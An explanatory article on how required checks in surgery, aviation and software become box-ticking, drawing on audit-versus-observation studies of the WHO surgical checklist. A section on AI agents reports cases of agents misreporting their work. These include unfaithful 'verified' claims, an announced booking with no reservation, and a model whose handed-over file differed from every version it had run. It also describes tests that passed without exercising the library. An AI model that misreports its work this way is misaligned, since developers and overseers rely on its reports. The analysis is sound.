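# Box-ticking and real checking in surgery, aviation and software, and what it teaches about AI agents

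## What is a required check, and when is it a real one?

A required check is an inspection or confirmation that a rule demands before work can continue or be accepted. Surgical teams must confirm the patient's identity before the anaesthetic, airline crews must confirm the position of the wing flaps (movable panels that give extra lift at low speed) before takeoff, and software teams must confirm the test results before releasing a new version of a program. The check usually leaves a trace, such as a tick on a form, a spoken phrase or a line in a database. A person can produce this trace in a second or two without making the check, and doing so is commonly called box-ticking.

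In surgery, aviation and software, people work through a list at a fixed point and finish with a sign-off, in which a named person states that the required checks are complete and the work may proceed. The fields differ in who asks the questions, who answers them and what evidence remains afterwards.

### The surgical checklist

The surgical checklist came out of a campaign for safer surgery that the World Health Organization (WHO) began in 2007. According to WHO's *Patient safety* (2014), an international group of surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses, patients and safety experts drew it up, and deaths and complications fell after eight hospitals tried it. The one-page list has 19 items in three parts, which the first edition of WHO's *Implementation Manual* calls sign-in, time-out and sign-out.

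Sign-in comes before anaesthesia and has seven items, covering the patient's identity, operation and consent; the mark on the skin where the surgeon will cut; the anaesthetic machine and drugs; the pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood; and the risks of allergy, a difficult airway and heavy bleeding. The time-out comes before the incision and also has seven items. Everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the team agrees aloud on the patient, procedure and site. Whoever was responsible for the antibiotic, usually the anaesthetist, confirms that it was given within the last 60 minutes. The surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each tell the others their concerns about the case, and someone confirms that the essential scans are on display. Sign-out comes before the patient leaves the room and has five items, covering the name of the operation actually performed, the count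 of sponges, needles and instruments, the labels on specimens, any faulty equipment, and the plan for recovery.

WHO (2009) tells hospitals to put one person in charge of the checklist, often the circulating nurse, who moves about the room and does not hand over instruments. This coordinator asks the questions aloud and may stop the team from going on until each item has a satisfactory answer, though WHO concedes that this power can alienate colleagues. Each part should take no more than a minute. WHO expects the list to work far less well on paper alone and warns against "rote recitation". The check is the conversation itself, and hospitals can choose whether to file the completed form in the patient's record.

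### The airline checklist

Airline crews run the "normal checklist" on every flight and have separate lists for emergencies. Degani and Wiener (1990), in *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, mention U.S. Air Service lists from 1920. The popular account of the checklist's origin, which *Can the surgical checklist reduce the risk of wrong site surgery* retells, starts later, in 1935, when a Boeing bomber crashed at an army competition because its pilot had forgotten to release a lock on the controls. Army pilots then wrote step-by-step lists for taxiing, takeoff, flight and landing.

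American rules require every airline to give its crews an approved check procedure for each type of aircraft, designed so that no crew member has to remember the items. At most airlines, a pilot nonetheless begins by setting the switches and controls from memory, moving across the panels in a practised order called the "flow". The crew then uses a printed or electronic list to confirm the settings. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010) describes this routine, called flow-then-check in this report, at three airlines.

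Pilots confirm items by challenge and response. One pilot reads an item aloud, and the other looks and answers with its state. Degani and Wiener thought "challenge-verification-response" a more accurate name, and verification is the most important part. In the full form, both pilots look before the second one answers. This gives the crew two safeguards, since the list backs up the pilot's memory and each pilot backs up the other. The purpose of checking twice is to trap errors, which in aviation means noticing and correcting them before they have consequences. Some airlines and air forces instead use a do-list, in which one pilot reads an item and the other sets it immediately. A do-list is more a set of instructions than a check, because nobody has set anything before the reading starts and there is no earlier work to confirm.

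How much the checklist covers depends on the airline's philosophy. For the Boeing 757, Degani and Wiener found one airline with 50 items between engine start and takeoff and another with 13. An ordinary paper checklist doesn't record which items the crew has done, so the crew relies on one of the pilots to say when it is finished.

### The definition of done

A software team usually writes its own list of checks. According to the Agile Alliance's glossary, programmers have a reputation for being careless when someone asks whether a feature is done. They tend to mean that they have finished programming it, but the person asking also wants to know whether anyone has tested and documented it. This led to the proverbial follow-up question of whether the work is done or "DONE-done". The glossary traces the remedy, a written list, to a 2002 article by Bill Wake on the inconsistent use of such words.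 By 2007, the practice of displaying the list in the team's room was widespread.

That list is the definition of done, the agreed conditions that work must meet to count as finished. Schwaber and Sutherland (2020), in *The Scrum Guide*, make it part of Scrum, a popular way of organising work into cycles of a month or less. A Scrum team may not release work that falls short of the definition, or even present it at the meeting where the team shows its results.

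A definition of done typically requires that the automated tests pass and that the code has been reviewed. Automated tests are small programs that run part of the code on a known input and compare the result with the expected one. In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed change before the team accepts it. Without these checks, the people who did the work are also the ones who declare it done. Schwaber and Sutherland make the developers responsible for meeting the definition, and they give no separate inspector the power to hold up the work as the hospital coordinator can.

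### Would it have come out differently?

In a substantive check, someone or something looks at the actual state of the work and could find it wrong. If the result would have been the same had the work been wrong, the check is empty. For example, if an anaesthetist would answer "given" even with the antibiotic still in its syringe, that answer is no evidence that the patient received it, even on days when the patient did.

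To tell whether a check was real, we have to ask what the pilot would have reported if the switch had been in the wrong position. A real check usually finds nothing, because the work is usually right, and a pilot who answers from habit is usually right for the same reason. So neither a clean result nor a correct answer shows that the check was real. Looking at the right switch doesn't show it either, if the pilot would have reported the expected setting whatever the switch's position.

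Whether a check is real also depends on the fault in question. Counting sponges can reveal that one is missing, but not that one was unsterile. Most checks are likewise real for some faults and empty for others, so a check should be judged by the faults it exists to catch. A few items on the surgical checklist don't fit the question well. Team introductions, for example, check almost nothing about the state of the work. WHO instead defends them on the grounds that people who have spoken aloud once are more likely to speak up later if something troubles them.

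Software developers can test a check by breaking the work on purpose and running the check again. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) did this with code written by AI systems. The systems had to produce a reusable library, a package of code for other programs to call, that would run an on-screen data table. The tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use the library. In one delivery, all 29 tests of column resizing passed. They still passed after the researchers disabled the library's resizing code, because the demonstration page contained its own copy of the behaviour and never called the library. In another delivery, which had also passed all 29 tests, disabling the library's resizing code made 12 fail. The perfect score gave evidence about the library only in the second delivery.

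*SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for AI programming, describes a test that checked, among other things, that a mail-handling function returned zero. The benchmark's designers replaced the whole body of the function with an instruction to return zero, and the test still passed.

In operating rooms and on passenger flights, the evidence has to come from watching people at work and from unplanned errors, because nobody can deliberately make an error, such as withholding an antibiotic, to find out whether the nurse notices.

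When two people check the same work, one person's answer may depend on the other's answer and hardly at all on the work. A second check is independent if the person making it hasn't first been told the first checker's answer, and primed if they already know it. The wording of a question can determine which kind of check it is. For the opening item of the sign-out, WHO lets the coordinator either ask what procedure the team performed or name the procedure and ask whether that is correct. The surgeon has to supply an answer to the first question but can answer the second with just a nod.

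### Three failures

People often use "box-ticking" for three very different failures that all leave a ticked box. Someone may record a check that nobody made. People may ask and answer the question without looking. Or someone may look carefully at the wrong thing. The cases in the table are invented.

| | "Antibiotic given" | "Flaps set" | "Tests pass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recorded but not made** | A nurse ticks the box after the operation. Nobody had asked the question. | A pilot calls the checklist complete. The crew never read it. | A developer ticks the entry without having run the tests. |
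| **Made without looking** | The nurse asks, and the anaesthetist answers "given" from habit. The full syringe is still on the tray. | One pilot reads "flaps", and the other answers "set" while watching the taxiway. | The developer runs the tests and reports a pass without reading the output, which lists two failures. |
| **Made properly, on the wrong thing** | The anaesthetist looks up the dose on the chart and finds it. It went in two hours ago. | The pilot looks at the flap lever, which is in the right position. The flaps on the wing have not moved. | The developer reads the output, and every test has passed. None of them touches the code that changed. |

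Recording an unmade check and answering without looking both count as box-ticking here, but looking at the wrong thing does not. The anaesthetist who read the chart did honest work, and an appeal to be more conscientious would change nothing. A question about the last 60 minutes would help, and the WHO list words it that way. The pilot who answers while watching the taxiway has not looked, but he may sincerely believe that the flaps are set because he remembers setting them, and he would be surprised to hear that he had skipped anything.

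The failures also differ in how easily an outsider can find them. Recorded compliance is the share of cases in which the paperwork or database shows the check as done. Observed performance is what an observer, a recording or an instrument shows was done. Comparing the two reveals checks that were recorded but never made. The comparison is less reliable for detecting answers given without looking, because an observer who hears the question and the answer may well count the item as performed unless she also follows the speaker's eyes. If someone looks carefully at the wrong thing, the check will appear done both in the paperwork and to the observer. This failure tends to come to light when the work fails, or when somebody deliberately breaks the work, as Ma and colleagues did.

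### When a program signs off

An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line for typing instructions to a computer. A harness is the software around the model that gives it instructions and tools and determines when its work is accepted. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four points at which a harness can call for checking: in the opening instructions, in reminders along the way, when the agent tries to finish, and just before acceptance, when a separate model reviews the result.

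An agent's final report may well include the word "verified". Like the nurse's tick, this is a sign-off, because others act on it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers rarely follow each of an agent's actions, so the report often becomes their main account of what it did. Agents that later resume the work depend on such records too. Also like the tick, the word can be written when the work has not been done. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that announces a flight booking, when what counts is whether the database holds a reservation. In a case from *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of agents that build other agents, the model GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it handed over differed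 from every version it had run.

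## How far do surgical checklist records match what observers see?

Hospitals usually judge their use of the surgical checklist from their own records. *Quality statement 6*, part of a standard from NICE, the body that advises the health service in England, measures use as the share of operations with a completed checklist. It suggests local data, such as electronic patient records, as the source. Many hospitals look close to perfect on this measure. Researchers who also watched or recorded the operations found that staff did far fewer checks than they had ticked off. Five of the studies below give both recorded and observed figures, and in all five the recorded figure was higher, by 24 to 96.5 percentage points.

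### Two operating rooms on video

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video of 45 gynaecological operations at a Copenhagen hospital with the patients' electronic records. The video came from an OR Black Box, which also records sound, the patient's vital signs and data from the surgical equipment. The department's version of the WHO checklist has 28 items, which appear only on a computer screen, where the circulating nurse ticks them off. The researchers counted an item as done if at least one person in the room spoke about it at the right stage of the operation. The teams did 47% of the items by that rule, but the nurses had ticked 89%.

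Every team held a sign-in and a time-out. Only 36 teams held a sign-out, but 42 records include one, so at least six records include a sign-out that does not appear on the video.

Part of the gap comes from the researchers' strict rule. Staff did check the anaesthetic machine and the pulse oximeter, but they almost never said so aloud, so the researchers marked both items as missing. Nurses counted the sponges and instruments aloud in all 45 operations, but in most of them they did so more than ten minutes before the surgeon closed the wound, which was too early to qualify. An early count is still a real check, but a weaker one, because a sponge can go missing afterwards.

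The rule can't explain the whole gap between the records and what the researchers observed. Nurses recorded team introductions in 43 operations, but the researchers heard them in three. Introductions are spoken, so the researchers should have heard them, although some may have happened before the time-out, when they would not have counted.

The nurse ticked either all or none of five of the sign-in items: the risk that stomach contents will enter the lungs, the need for antibiotics, the risk of heavy bleeding, the display of scans, and the check of the anaesthetic machine. In 31 operations the nurse ticked all five. In the other 14 the nurse ticked none, perhaps because most of these items belong to the anaesthetic team. On the videos, however, teams discussed the stomach contents in 30 operations and the scans in only one, so it is very unlikely that the nurse ticked each item on hearing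 the answer.

*Reported Versus Observed Surgical Safety Checklist Time-Out Adherence in the Hybrid OR* (Rennie, Soenens and colleagues, 2026) made a larger comparison at a Belgian hospital. It examined only the time-out, in 212 endovascular procedures, in which surgeons work inside the blood vessels, guided by imaging equipment built into the room. Teams began a time-out in 87.7% of the procedures. On average they reported completing 95.5% of the items, but video showed that they completed 46.8%. Completion was lower on video than in the teams' reports for nearly every item except the patient's name. Teams with more experienced surgeons were less likely to start the time-out or do it thoroughly.

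The two observed averages, 47% and 46.8%, are so close partly by luck, since the hospitals used different checklists and only the Danish figure includes the sign-in and sign-out. Luck is less likely to explain the gap between records and observations, because in both studies staff recorded about twice as much as the researchers observed.

Rennie and colleagues suspect that routine use of the list had turned into ticking boxes to satisfy administrators. Their video can show that people left items out, but not why. It does provide some evidence about electronic checklists, which are often blamed. In *Mining the Gap*, a commentary on the study, Turley and Brindle (2026) note that teams used a paper list in 70 procedures and an electronic one in 142. Teams with the electronic list covered fewer items, but they communicated and took part about as well as the others. Turley and Brindle had worried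 that a screen would draw people away from the conversation.

### Live observers and audio

The widest gap comes from a hospital that set out to improve its own practice. Brown, Bermingham and colleagues (2021), in *Surgical safety checklist audits may be misleading!*, report that an audit of the patient notes put compliance at 100%, while observers in the operating rooms put it at 3.5%. Observed compliance rose to 63% after the hospital changed the form and coached its staff.

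*Use of surgical safety checklists in Australian operating theatres* reports that observers at 11 hospitals saw teams complete 27% of the checklist on average, while the medical records showed 86%. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Another Way to Verify Checklist Compliance* (2017), Salgado and colleagues used sound recordings instead of observers at an American hospital that had previously reported 97.6% compliance. The recordings showed that teams executed the checklist precisely 73.6% of the time.

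| Study | Measure | Recorded or reported | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Compliance with the checklist | 100% | 3.5% |
| *Use of surgical safety checklists in Australian operating theatres* | Items completed | 86% | 27% |
| Rennie and colleagues | Time-out items completed | 95.5% | 46.8% |
| Møller and colleagues | Items completed, all three parts | 89% | 47% |
| Salgado and colleagues | Checklist executed precisely | 97.6% | 73.6% |

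Other researchers watched operations but did not compare each one with its own record. Their figures can only be compared with the hospitals' overall reported figures, which is a less precise test, but their samples are larger and more varied.

Pickering and colleagues (2013), in *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist*, observed 294 operations in five British hospitals, where the checklist was compulsory and audits had shown it in use in 95% of cases. Teams attempted a time-out in 87.4% of the operations and a sign-out in 8.8%. When they attempted a time-out, they communicated all the required information in 54.9% of cases, and the whole team was present in 77.4%. The hospitals also differed widely, which an audit figure of 95% would not have shown. Teams attempted a time-out in 42% of operations at one hospital and in every operation at another, and the share of time-outs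 with all the information ranged from 15% to 83%. Surgical specialty made no difference to how often teams attempted either part, so the researchers suspected that the culture of each hospital did.

*Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) found the same contrast within the time-out at an American children's hospital. Staff recorded the time-out as complete in every case, but teams did most of its items incorrectly or not at all. The researchers attributed this to how the hospital had introduced the checklist.

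In Colorado, more than 90% of the hospitals that answered a survey said they had adopted the state's version of the checklist. Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues then had observers watch 854 operations in ten hospitals (*Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, 2015). Teams covered fewer than half of the items due before anaesthesia, and three hospitals completed that part in 5% of cases or fewer. Only 71% of the observers saw the physicians take an active part, 9% wrote that most of the team did not pay attention, and 4% wrote that the team was "just going through the motions". These judgements are impressions, and a team that looked bored may still have been listening, but they are among the few data on checks done without attention.

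### Which items go missing

Teams do not drop checklist items at random, and some of the Copenhagen results show which ones they tend to keep. The observed percentages for the sign-out cover only operations in which it took place, and the recorded percentages cover only those in which the nurse documented one.

| Item | Part | Heard on video | Ticked in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity | Time-out | 100% | 100% |
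| Procedure | Time-out | 100% | 100% |
| Surgeon's expected difficulties | Time-out | 69% | 91% |
| Anaesthetist's expected difficulties | Time-out | 22% | 89% |
| Team introductions | Time-out | 7% | 96% |
| Concerns about recovery | Sign-out | 64% | 98% |
| Count of sponges, needles and instruments | Sign-out | 42% | 100% |
| Equipment problems | Sign-out | 8% | 95% |

The Colorado teams confirmed the patient and procedure in at least 95% of cases. They introduced themselves in 30%, heard the anaesthetist's concerns in 39% and discussed the likely blood loss in 19%. In the 11 Australian hospitals, observers saw teams confirm the patient in 99% of operations and the procedure in 97%, but saw them confirm the instrument count in 56%.

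Teams perform poorly on the sign-out as a whole. Riley, Etheridge and colleagues (2024), in *Remote Assessment of Real-World Surgical Safety Checklist Performance*, analysed OR Black Box data from 7,243 operations at seven North American centres. Teams held a time-out in 98.4% of operations and a debrief, the equivalent of the sign-out, in 62.3%. About three quarters of the staff stopped and took part in the time-out, compared with just over half for the debrief. In Salgado's recordings, the sponge and needle count appears in 43% of cases and the question about faulty equipment in 22%. By this stage the operation has already succeeded or failed, and people are starting to leave. Pickering and colleagues concluded that the sign-out probably does not fit how operating rooms normally work.

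*Attitudes and compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist* describes an exception in China, where observers saw teams at five sites complete the checklist before the patient left in 97% of operations. The health ministry's version of the list kept three of WHO's five sign-out items, and teams covered those more than 97% of the time. They discussed the other two less often, covering equipment problems in 66% of operations and the plan for recovery in 28%. Staff can therefore hold a sign-out almost every time and still often skip the items that require discussion.

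A team in a hurry keeps the questions that are easiest to answer from habit and drops the ones that could tell it something new. Everyone in the room normally knows who the patient is and what the operation will be, and one person can confirm both in a few words. Only the anaesthetist knows what is worrying them, and they have to think of an answer, which may be long or awkward. The best figures in the table call for caution, because a score of 100% for identity shows that someone said the name aloud each time but not that anyone looked at the wristband.

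Checking the patient's identity and the procedure is still worthwhile, because one sentence may prevent the catastrophe of operating on the wrong patient. But a team that covers half the list probably gets less than half of its value, because WHO designed much of the list to make people talk, and those are the parts teams leave out. Introductions are the clearest example. Riley and colleagues found that teams that introduced themselves went on to complete 31.3% of the time-out's prompts, against 18.7% for other teams, and more of their staff stopped what they were doing. This may only mean that conscientious teams do everything more often, but it is also consistent with WHO's hope that people who have spoken once will speak again.

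Biffl and colleagues defend the teams. They argue that people who work together every day do not need to give their names, and that there may be little to say about expected blood loss in a routine hernia repair. Anaesthetists often see the patient in a waiting area just before the operation, so they may have done their part of the sign-in before anyone could observe it. All of this may well be true, and it would justify leaving some items out, but not ticking them anyway. If the Copenhagen nurses had left introductions blank because everybody knew everybody, the record would have been accurate, and the hospital could have asked whether it needed the item. Staff elsewhere do leave the box empty. *Improving Compliance With the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*, an audit at a Sudanese hospital in 2025, found introductions documented in only 22 of its initial 101 operation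 records.

A brief time-out can also be a real check. *Prospective Investigation of the Operating Room Time-Out Process* describes 166 observed time-outs, most of which took less than a minute. Teams halted ten of them because of a safety concern, which could not have happened if everyone had simply been reciting.

### What each method can detect

Asking staff is the easiest way to measure checklist use, but it tends to give the highest figures. *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist* (Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues, 2018) reports that 99.4% of staff who answered a survey at the university hospital in Graz, Austria, said they used the checklist. When the hospital collected the paper forms without warning, teams had used one in 93.1% of operations and completed it in 57.2%. The near-universal use reported in Ontario after the checklist became compulsory there also came from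 the hospitals' own reports.

A chart audit can cover every operation in a hospital, which no observer can. But a member of the team fills in the chart. Turley and Brindle point out that this person is reporting partly on their own compliance and may be under pressure to report good results. In Copenhagen, the chart also did not record when the team did each item or who had stopped to listen.

Charts can also omit checks that teams performed. When Sendlhofer and colleagues sent pairs of observers to watch 136 operations in Graz, the observers noted eight sign-ins that the team had performed but not documented. In Copenhagen, teams confirmed the patient's identity at sign-in in all 45 operations, but the nurses ticked it in only 39. Such omissions don't harm the patient, but they suggest that staff sometimes fill in the form as a separate job, only loosely connected to the check.

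Observers can catch things that a checklist doesn't record. In Graz, they saw a coordinator tick boxes after the team had given no answer, and coordinators who asked the questions and answered them themselves. One team had ticked the time-out items during the sign-in. In another operation, somebody mentioned a mismatch in the surgical site, but the time-out continued anyway, and the completed checklist may not have shown the problem.

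Observers can affect what they record because people behave differently when they know someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. *Adherence to the Pediatric Preinduction Checklist Is Improved When Parents Are Engaged* reports that in 484 observed checklists before children's operations, staff covered a median of five points when parents were present and two when they were not. Having an audience might explain some of the difference, but parents also know the child's allergies and weight, so they may have helped with the answers.

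Biffl and colleagues tried to avoid the Hawthorne effect by using observers from the operating room staff, whose presence would not seem strange. The teams did not know that anyone was assessing them. In Graz, the department heads had a week's notice. Sendlhofer and colleagues argue that the observers apparently did not change the teams' habits, because they still saw frequent errors, but the teams might have made even more errors unobserved. If being watched improved the teams' performance in these studies, the gap between the records and ordinary practice is wider than the measured one.

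Cameras reduce this problem but don't remove it. The OR Black Box had been running in the Copenhagen department for nearly a year before the study, long enough for people to stop noticing it, though all of them had agreed in writing to be recorded. Video also lets several people replay the same minute and argue about it, as the Copenhagen researchers did for most of their cases. They could also count who had paused. On average, 86% of those present were paying attention at the start of the sign-in, 77% during the time-out and 66% during the sign-out. Audio alone is cheaper and meets less resistance from staff, but it misses gestures and silent checks. Salgado and colleagues used it to establish that the room was quiet for fewer than half of the checks, and for only 20% of those at the end.

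All these methods depend heavily on speech, so they record a check when an anaesthetist answers from habit and miss one when the anaesthetist silently reads the pulse oximeter.

### How a score can fall to 3.5%

What observers count matters at least as much as whether they use a camera or a clipboard. The 45 Copenhagen operations score 100% for holding a time-out, 47% for the share of the 28 items covered, and zero if an operation passes only when the team covers every item, because the best team covered 72%. Al Abbas, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *The Operating Room Black Box*, found a similar split in 3,879 operations at one American hospital, with 100% for holding the time-out and 61% for the quality of its content.

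A team can do most of a long checklist and still rarely complete all of it. Suppose that a team has an 84% chance of completing each of WHO's 19 items, and that missing one item makes it no more likely to miss another. Its chance of completing all of them is 0.84 to the power of 19, or 3.6%. Real lapses tend to cluster, so a hospital with the same average would complete every item more often than this. Even so, staff could have done much of the checklist and still produced a figure like the 3.5% that Brown and colleagues found.

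The 100% in the notes is still alarming, because if the notes had been accurate, observers would have found 100% even under the strictest rule. But the size of the gap depends on the rule, so studies that count items in both the records and the observations are a safer guide to how much the records overstate checking. In those studies, the gap was 42 percentage points in Copenhagen, 49 in Belgium and 59 across the 11 Australian hospitals. Some of the Copenhagen gap consists of checks that staff made silently or too early.

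## Do surgical checklists improve outcomes once they are compulsory?

Hospitals around the world adopted the surgical checklist largely because of one study. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested it for WHO in eight hospitals, from Seattle to a district hospital in Tanzania, and deaths fell by nearly half. The Canadian province of Ontario then made a checklist compulsory and published how often each hospital said it used one. The hospitals reported near-perfect use, but Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, found hardly any difference in outcomes between patients treated before and after the change.

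| | WHO pilot | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Ontario's small fall in deaths may be due to chance. Urbach and colleagues put the odds ratio at 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.80 to 1.03. An odds ratio compares the odds of dying after the change with the odds before it. When deaths are this rare, it is almost the same as the ratio of the two death rates, so the data fit anything from a 20% fall to a 3% rise, but not the 47% fall in the pilot. No single hospital had a significant change in deaths. Six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more. Chance alone would produce two or three of each.

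Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% after that. By 2013 almost all large community hospitals reported 99% or 100%. A designated coordinator, often a nurse, typically decided whether each operation counted as having used the checklist.

### Was the checklist used?

Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health wrote the editorial that accompanied the Ontario study. He thought the checklist had probably failed because it was "not actually used", according to The Hospitalist's *Surgical checklists failed to improve outcomes*. He argued that gaming of figures on checklist use is universal, and pointed to the low completion that researchers had found in Britain and the Netherlands. He also advised against making the checklist compulsory before it had become normal practice. In an interview with AHRQ PSNet, an American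 government website on patient safety, Leape admitted to "a very strong bias" in favour of checklists and said he had at first thought something must be wrong with the study.

Urbach and colleagues accept that poor use could explain their result. But Leape's evidence for that explanation came from other countries, so we can estimate how little real use it would require in Ontario. Suppose that properly used checklists cut deaths by 47%, as in the pilot, and that merely ticked ones have no effect. Ontario's fall in deaths of about 8.5% would then mean that teams used the checklist properly in about 18% of operations (8.5 ÷ 47) and merely ticked it in the rest. The confidence interval allows a wide range of shares, including 43% if deaths fell by 20% and zero if they did not fall.

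A share of 18% is possible, since observers elsewhere have put proper use of the checklist anywhere between 3.5% and 73.6%, depending on the hospital and on what they counted. But the calculation is crude. It treats each checklist as either fully real or worthless, although a team that did half the list may have got some of the benefit. It attributes the whole fall in deaths to the checklist, although surgical deaths tend to decline over time. It also assumes that teams were equally diligent in safe and dangerous operations. If they took the list seriously in heart surgery and rushed through it before cataract operations, a small share of real use could have prevented a larger share of deaths.

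The answer depends most on the assumed 47%. The table shows how the answer changes if the checklist is less effective than the pilot suggested.

| If substantive use cuts deaths by | Share of substantive use that fits Ontario | Range allowed by the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 47% (the whole pilot) | 18% | 0 to 43% |
| 33% (the pilot's four hospitals in rich countries) | 25% | 0 to 60% |
| 20% | 42% | 0 to 100% |
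| 8.5% | 100% | 0 to 100% |

In the last row, every team uses the checklist properly and it does little good. Ontario's death rates fit that row as well as the first, so we can't tell from them whether the checklist was effective but skipped, or carried out but weak. The complication rates don't settle this either. Complications fell by 36% in the pilot, and the most favourable end of Ontario's interval is a 10% fall. If substantive use had the same effect in Ontario as in the pilot, it would have occurred in a little over a quarter of operations at most. However, Urbach and colleagues counted complications from administrative records, which they concede are less reliable than a review of patients' charts.

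To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know both how teams carried out the checklist and what happened to the patients. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes*, a 2022 systematic review, describes such research as scarce.

### Too soon, or too safe?

The journal printed letters about the Ontario study in June 2014, together with Urbach, Govindarajan and Baxter's *Author reply*. The dispute continued in 2019, when the *British Medical Journal* published *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* David Urbach and the surgeon Justin Dimick argued that the checklist was being hyped, while Alex Haynes and Atul Gawande, who had both worked on the pilot, disagreed.

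Haynes and Gawande object that the Ontario study looked for an effect too early, and Leape also doubted that any effect would appear within three months. But Urbach and colleagues counted outcomes from three to six months after each hospital introduced its checklist, and they found similar results with longer and shorter periods. The objection is also hard to reconcile with the pilot, where researchers began collecting results in the first week of checklist use and still saw deaths fall by half.

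The pilot hospitals had help that many in Ontario may have lacked. Each had a local investigator leading the work and the support of its managers. The researchers visited every hospital and told each one where its existing practice fell short, and the study covered only one to four operating rooms per hospital. Almost all the Ontario hospitals said they had run some kind of educational programme, but the province didn't require formal team training. If this difference in support explains the results, the problem was how Ontario introduced the checklist, and waiting longer might not have helped.

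Haynes and Gawande also object that most of Ontario's patients were at little risk. About 61% went home the same day, and one operation in five was on the eye. Such patients rarely die, so a checklist can save few of them, but they also add little to the death rate and so can't hide a large effect among everyone else. Deaths fell from 1.71% to 1.58% among patients who stayed in hospital, and from 4.51% to 4.12% among emergency patients. Proportionally, both falls are close to the 8.5% fall for the whole province, and both could be due to chance.

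A study of children partly answers both objections. *Effect of surgical safety checklists on pediatric surgical complications in Ontario* (O'Leary, Wijeysundera and Crawford, 2016) compared a full year before the mandate with a full year after hospitals had begun to report checklist use. It covered 28,772 operations at 116 hospitals, and more than 90% of the children were inpatients. The complication rate was 4.08% before and 4.12% after (odds ratio 1.01, confidence interval 0.90 to 1.14). A reduction as large as the pilot's would have been obvious. A few hospitals had adopted a checklist as early as 2008, so the "before" year may include some checklist use, which would make a real effect look smaller.

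O'Leary and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect, in which a checklist can do little for patients who already have few serious complications. Only one child in the study died, too few to test whether the checklist prevents deaths. The researchers also point out that reported compliance, again above 98%, did not measure how well teams completed the list or whether staff took an interest.

### Was the pilot's effect too large?

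Urbach and Dimick find it implausible that confirming names and a few routine steps could halve deaths, especially as modern hospitals already required most of those steps. The pilot compared each hospital's results before and after it adopted the checklist, with no control group, so any other improvement over the same period would look like an effect of the checklist. In the four hospitals in rich countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which may have been due to chance. The fall in complications there, from 10.3% to 7.1%, was more convincing.

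Results from individual hospitals suggest what the checklist may have changed. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, including giving antibiotics on time and completing a sponge count. At one hospital in a poorer country, staff gave antibiotics correctly to 30% of patients before the checklist and 96% after, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Antibiotics prevent such infections, so the checklist plausibly helped. A hospital that already gives nearly all its antibiotics on time has much less to gain.

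At one of the rich-country hospitals, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though staff completed all six steps for 94.1% of patients before the checklist and 94.2% afterwards. A published response to the 2019 debate argues that a checklist can improve outcomes only by changing what people do. If so, either something the researchers didn't measure changed at this hospital, or the checklist didn't cause the fall. The new team briefings may have caused it, but the researchers couldn't measure how often teams held them. Staff may also have taken more care because they knew they were in a study. Haynes and colleagues found that a data collector's presence in the room didn't affect the results, but people can feel watched without an observer there.

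Even in the pilot, staff completed all six steps for only 56.7% of patients after the checklist came in. The 47% drop in deaths therefore occurred with incomplete use, and if the checklist caused it, full use might reduce deaths further.

### A randomised trial in Norway

Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, ran a stepped-wedge trial at two Norwegian hospitals, which is a stronger test than a before-and-after comparison. In this design, every group eventually gets the treatment, and chance decides the order. Five surgical specialties worked without the checklist for three months, then adopted it one at a time, three or four weeks apart. Because some specialties had the checklist while others were still waiting, researchers could separate its effect from a general trend. The design also suits a treatment that doctors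 already believe in, because no group is permanently denied it.

Complications fell from 19.9% of operations without the checklist to 11.5% of those in which teams used all three parts of it. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which may have been chance. The death rate fell from 1.9% to 0.2% at the smaller hospital and hardly changed at the larger one.

Urbach and Dimick object that the 11.5% figure leaves out operations in which the teams didn't comply. A randomised trial should normally count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, because people who follow instructions may differ from those who don't. Haugen and colleagues left out 820 of the 3,083 operations performed after the checklist was introduced. They also report the figure with those operations included, which is 12.4%, still far below 19.9%.

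The published percentages also imply that about 15% of the 820 had complications. That rate is higher than where teams used the whole checklist but lower than before the checklist existed. Using part of a checklist may do some good, or something else may have been improving too. After Haugen and colleagues adjusted for specialty, the patient's health and the date of the operation, the odds of a complication were still nearly twice as high without the checklist. But they made that adjustment only for operations where teams used the whole checklist, not for the figure that counts everyone.

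Urbach and Dimick also complain that the trial was not properly blind. Surgeons and ward doctors recorded the complications, and the surgeons knew whether they were using the checklist, though the researchers had not told them which outcomes the trial would measure. These weaknesses are real, but they would have to be severe to produce a fall in complications of more than a third. The trial is good evidence that a checklist introduced with training can reduce complications, but it does not settle whether one reduces deaths.

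### Complete and incomplete checklists

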